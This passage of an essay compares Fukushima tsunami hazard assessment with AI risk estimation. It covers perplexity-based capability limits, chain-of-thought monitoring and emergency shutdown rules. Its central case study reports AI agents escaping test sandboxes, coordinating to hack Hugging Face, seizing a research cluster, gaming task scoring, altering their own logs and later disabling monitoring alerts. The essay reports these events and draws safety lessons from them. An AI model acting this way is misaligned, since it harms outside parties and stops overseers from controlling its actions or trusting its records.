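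The agents did not act independently either, because they had found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked at 533 agents that were already using the message board before the attack. More than 90% of them soon joined the attack. Suppose OpenAI had first tested 1,000 such agents one at a time and none had attacked anything. The same rule would have put the rate below 3 in 1,000, which implies at most one or two attackers among 533 agents. That estimate would have been far below the actual number, about 480, because tests on single agents cannot measure a tendency that appears only in groups.

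Incident reports are a less complete record than test results, and developers hold most of the details. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the July break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to a summary in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Nobody can turn such a count into a rate without knowing how many runs there were and what qualified as an incident. One of the studies in Hatz's review recommends that developers decide in advance which kinds of event they must report. Otherwise the count will depend on how hard each company looks for incidents.

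### The list of threats

AI developers start from a list of ways a model could cause harm, much as tsunami engineers start from a list of faults. Wasil and colleagues list eight, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, misinformation, concentration of power, loss of control, and a catch-all for national security threats that the other seven miss. Including the catch-all is more honest than leaving a blank, as JSCE did for the trench off Fukushima. But nobody can test for a threat that hasn't been described, so there is no way to check whether a model has crossed the catch-all's threshold.

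Listing threats separately can also hide combinations. In 2002 JSCE assigned a maximum earthquake to each region of sea separately, but in 2011 several regions ruptured together. The July break-in likewise belongs under two of the headings, because it was both a cyberattack and a loss of control. It began in an ordinary test of cyber skills, and no person had ordered it. A team that checked only whether the models could help human hackers and another that checked only whether a single model would try to escape could both have missed it.

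### Capability thresholds

Because the probability of these scenarios is so hard to estimate, developers often use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which extra safeguards become compulsory. After the break-in, OpenAI set one at the capability of its GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model at or above that level uses software tools during an evaluation or reinforcement learning (training in which an automatic score rewards successful attempts at tasks), a monitor must now read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. For the stronger Astra models, which OpenAI thinks may have "cyber-critical" capabilities, monitors must run whenever the model uses tools.

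Like a design basis, a threshold of this kind fixes a level in advance and ties it to a definite duty. But a design basis also requires the plant to withstand the event. OpenAI's rule establishes when monitoring is necessary but leaves open whether the monitoring will be good enough.

A model's danger also depends on more than its capability. OpenAI describes the unreleased model that drove most of the July attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model stood out for its persistence, and METR refers to it as a "highly-persistent internal model". Two models with the same test scores may differ greatly in how long they keep trying when a task seems impossible, and in what they will do to finish it.

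### A limit based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an industry-wide threshold in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text, and published OpenAI's figures as a first step. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

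A language model begins its training by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. This stage is called pretraining. To score the result, researchers give the model *N* tokens of text it has not seen and record the probability *p*ᵢ it gave to each token that actually came next. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

and the perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better. The log-perplexities below are Pachocki's, taken from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the conversion assumes natural logarithms.

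| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | The range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities |

Pachocki wants developers to commit to a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a replacement for today's chain-of-thought monitors. In the same passage, Pachocki admits to not knowing what the next capabilities will be and adds that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

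The admission explains the main attraction of the idea. A limit on general predictive ability might hold back dangers that nobody has listed, just as building on higher ground protects a plant from a wave of any origin, while a list of threats protects only against the threats on it. The limit would also be set before anyone saw the results, which makes it harder to argue against.

But it would cover only one stage of training. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls the measure "an excellent research tool" and published Anthropic's own curve, but notes that the measure omits reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining score,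 but o3 scores 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o only 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

The gap is even wider over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model could do far more. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Japan's standard magnitude 6.5 earthquake had the same weakness because it bounded only the shaking.

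By Lorica's account, Kaplan warns that a limit would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. The shift to reinforcement learning is more worrying, because OpenAI found that during one such run before the July break-in, agents probed the limits of their environment more and more often, and the training then rewarded this behaviour. A cap on pretraining alone could therefore move effort into the stage where this kind of misbehaviour grew.

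Comparing companies is also difficult because their models divide text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the sum of −ln *p*ᵢ is 1,200 for both. A model that divides the passage into 1,200 tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.0, while one that divides it into 1,600 has a log-perplexity of 0.75 and seems to have passed a limit of 0.8 that the first has not reached. Davidmanheim argues that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so the unadjusted measure would put Anthropic closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this distortion but does not settle which text to use. OpenAI's figures come from its private code, which competitors cannot test on unless OpenAI shares it, and shared text can end up in training data. A neutral body could hold a secret test text, but it would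 need access to every company's models.

Another risk is that developers could game the measure. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks a developer could easily make a model's perplexity worse while hardly affecting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks most alternatives would be even easier to manipulate.

Even an honestly reported and comparable score would not show where to set the limit. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. A limit of 0.70 would look as precise as TEPCO's 5.7 m but would be less closely tied to actual danger, since engineers at least knew how high the pumps stood. Perplexity is better suited to triggering a review that uses other measurements to determine whether training may continue.

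### Where a model differs from a trench

The trench off Fukushima stayed much the same between 1966, when TEPCO obtained its first permit, and 2011, though people's knowledge of it changed. By contrast, the hazard from advanced AI can grow while a developer is still measuring it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since 2022. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

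Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the slower rate and less than five months at the faster one. TEPCO expected JSCE's review of the tsunami source to last about three years. A review of that length would finish only slightly late at the slower rate, but at the faster rate developers would pass the limit soon after the review began.

The acceleration may not last. OpenAI has published scores for only 13 models, and few of them date from after the break. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet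 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices show no such break, and that METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use longer outputs. Until researchers settle this, a schedule for redoing hazard estimates has to work at either speed. One way is to require a new estimate after a set amount of progress rather than on fixed dates.

Unlike a trench, an AI system may also behave differently when it is being observed. Wasil and colleagues cited evidence in 2024 that AI systems sometimes recognise when they are in a test, and Pachocki expects this to become more common. A good result may then mean that the model is safe, or only that it behaves well in tests. More tests of the same kind cannot show which is true, just as TEPCO's 145 simulations could not reveal a fault they left out. Wasil and colleagues suggest testing the developer's tools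 instead. Researchers would train some models to ignore instructions when the models seem to be unobserved, mix them with ordinary models that give identical answers, and see whether the tools can identify them from their internal workings.

Sand deposits from the Jogan tsunami extended the record of past tsunamis, but AI has no older evidence that could extend its record. Comparable AI systems have existed for months or a few years, and results from one model apply only partly to its successor.

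AI developers have an advantage over TEPCO, which could do nothing about the plate boundary. They add a model's abilities themselves and can stop. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models after July, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. A developer that doubts its estimate of the hazard can keep the hazard from growing while it checks, although this costs money and gives competitors time to catch up.

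### What the two cases share

The comparison with Fukushima fits the people estimating the hazards better than it fits the hazards themselves. In both fields, a short record without a disaster rules out very little.

Experts in both fields also share assumptions. Japan's utilities all relied on JSCE's method, so an omission in its table affected every plant on that coast. AI developers depend heavily on reading a model's chain of thought to check its behaviour. Pachocki calls this one of the "currently dominant" methods and expects it to become less reliable. If models learn to do their important reasoning without writing it down, this check could weaken at several companies at about the same time, and agreement among the companies would not be reassuring.

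Like nuclear operators, AI developers assess their own hazards. They choose which tests to run and which results to publish, and a finding of high risk can delay a valuable product. Chubu Electric's selection of earthquake waves at Hamaoka shows how such pressure can bias an assessment when the reviewer sees only the final set. AI developers have similar freedom because a test result may depend on the wording of the instructions, the number of attempts and the software around the model, and a developer could try many combinations before reporting one. The remedy proposed for Hamaoka would apply to AI with little change. Developers would commit to the test conditions beforehand and give reviewers the results of every run.

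### The isolation that failed in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to break into a piece of software. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. OpenAI had tested the sandboxes and trusted them. To see what the models could do, it left out many of the safeguards that protect its public products. Its chain-of-thought monitors were also not running on these tests.

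Both kinds of isolation failed. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had unsolvable tasks and were looking for a way to be marked as successful anyway. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The effort was harmful, and it was also useless because OpenAI's scoring system did not contain the check the agents were trying to defeat.

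The sandboxes had much the same role as the "dry site" at Fukushima Daiichi. Each agent had its own sandbox, but all the sandboxes relied on one shared internal service, so flaws in that service opened many of them at once. Adding more sandboxes that relied on the same service would have helped no more than adding another generator in the same basement at Fukushima.

There had been warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents brought down the shared service, and the security team rebuilt it. OpenAI writes that the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Tests resumed. Within days the agents had rebuilt the board, and by 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face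 announced the intrusion. By then, agents had also taken control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

TEPCO's managers had seen the alarming number and referred it elsewhere. OpenAI says the observation never reached the people who decided to restart its tests. An organisation can fix the second problem more easily, with a rule about who must be told of such events. However, this is OpenAI's own account, and its agreement with METR excluded the company's safeguards and response from the investigation.

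METR still had far more access than most outsiders have had. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read raw records of about 1,300 agent runs, with the help of AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and says it stands by its conclusions. It also acknowledges that, when drafting the report, it took into account the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators, which an inspector with a legal right of entry would not have to do.

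The investigators had to deal with deliberate tampering, a problem geologists do not face when ploughing and erosion damage the sand deposits left by floods. Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the records METR examined, so that the logs no longer matched what the agents had done. The changes METR found were small trials, and the agents' written reasoning described their purpose as fooling the automatic scorer rather than people. METR could not rule out larger changes that it had missed.

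### Whether the break-in was foreseeable

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after the Hugging Face hack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that this makes the company a public nuisance under state law. California wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). No court has yet tested these claims.

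The observations in late May support California's case, and so does how little the remedy required. The state may have an easier case on this second point than Fukushima's evacuees, who had to argue about how high a hypothetical seawall would have been. OpenAI already had working monitors but had not switched them on for these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

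Hindsight makes that last claim look stronger than it is. OpenAI used what it learned from investigating the incident to make its monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, so a monitor from early July might have done worse. Seeing agents swap messages in May was also different from foreseeing that hundreds of them would attack another company, just as knowing that a flood could stop the pumps was different from expecting a flood.

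OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. TEPCO also pointed out that other utilities used the same method. A judge may accept common practice as evidence that one company was no worse than the rest. But if every major lab had already identified the problem, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

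### Two readings of Fukushima

One lesson from Fukushima is that a lack of past harm is weak evidence of safety, so designers must protect against the worst case. Wasil and colleagues make a similar argument, quoting the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote after the Challenger shuttle disaster that earlier flights without a catastrophe were "no guarantee" for the next one unless engineers completely understood the fault. By this reasoning, an AI developer must show that a model is safe, even if the model has caused no harm so far.

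The worst case for advanced AI has no definite size. An engineer who assumes the largest possible earthquake can still calculate a specific water level, but the worst outcome on Wasil and colleagues' list is human extinction, and nobody can give that a monetary value. In the break-even calculation used earlier for flood protection, the risk needed to justify a measure shrinks as the possible loss grows. If the loss has no limit, that threshold falls to zero and every precaution is justified. The bound then cannot help anyone choose between precautions, even ones that exclude each other, such as stopping all AI research and hurrying to build AI for defence.

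Another lesson is that people in charge set aside evidence of the danger, namely the sand on the Sendai plain and the 15.7 m calculation. On this reading, the remedy is to observe better and to make sure that findings reach someone who must act on them. This fits the July 2026 break-in well. Switching on the monitors or passing on a report from May would have been enough to prevent it, and nobody needed to imagine an unlimited catastrophe to do either.

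But better observation works only if a danger leaves evidence before it causes harm. Almost nobody in Japan was looking for a magnitude 9 earthquake. A model's next capability may show no sign in today's tests, and models that recognise tests or alter logs make the available evidence less reliable. Observation is the better guide to known kinds of failure, which probably include most near-term failures, but it gives little protection against a capability that nobody has thought to test for.

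The worst-case approach becomes usable when it is used to identify which protection fails instead of how much harm could follow. TEPCO could answer the ministry's 1997 question about a doubled tsunami height without expecting such a wave. A developer can likewise assume that a sandbox leaks, and trace what the agents inside could reach and who would notice. OpenAI could have done this for ExploitGym without estimating the chance of a leak, and would have found that the agents could reach a shared service, then the internet, with no monitoring in place.

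### Preparing for a failure

Under OpenAI's new emergency rules, monitors page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It eventually wants shutdown in severe cases to be automatic.

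Under the 30-minute rule, doubt now leads to a pause, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The rule would probably have been fast enough in July, when an agent shared working Hugging Face credentials on the 10th and agents ran their first commands on the company's servers the next day. Faster agents would leave less time, and frequent false alarms would tempt staff to dismiss alerts without checking them properly.

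Such a plan works only if the monitor detects the problem, somebody responds, and the order to stop takes effect. If these steps are independent and their chances of success are 95%, 90% and 95%, the plan succeeds 81% of the time. But they are probably not independent. Boone reports that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An agent that can cause an emergency may then also be able to prevent the response, just as a flood can carry off the portable pumps that FLEX provides for responding to it. Like a backup generator placed on high ground, the controls for halting a model should therefore be kept out of the model's reach, on separate systems with separate credentials.

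An AI developer can at least rehearse emergencies more realistically than a nuclear operator can. American nuclear crews practise with portable pumps without connecting them to a working reactor, whereas an AI company can stop its agents during normal operation, time how long that takes, and count how many keep running. Such drills interrupt work, but they would replace assumed percentages with measured ones.

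People outside the company mainly need to hear about failures soon enough to act. Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's involvement only after OpenAI had traced the activity on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. Several authors in Hatz's review want one outside body with a clear duty to audit developers or respond to incidents. A reporting rule that included near misses, such as unexpected contact between agents, would have covered the observations of late May. Other developers could then have checked their own sandboxes before any break-in.

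None of these measures helps much once a model is outside its developer's control. A company can halt a model that runs on its own computers, but if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or somebody steals them, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Hatz notes that releasing weights has no direct parallel in nuclear proliferation. OpenAI expects that many other models, including openly available ones, will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. For the openly available models, the developer's last chance to apply a limit is the decision to publish.
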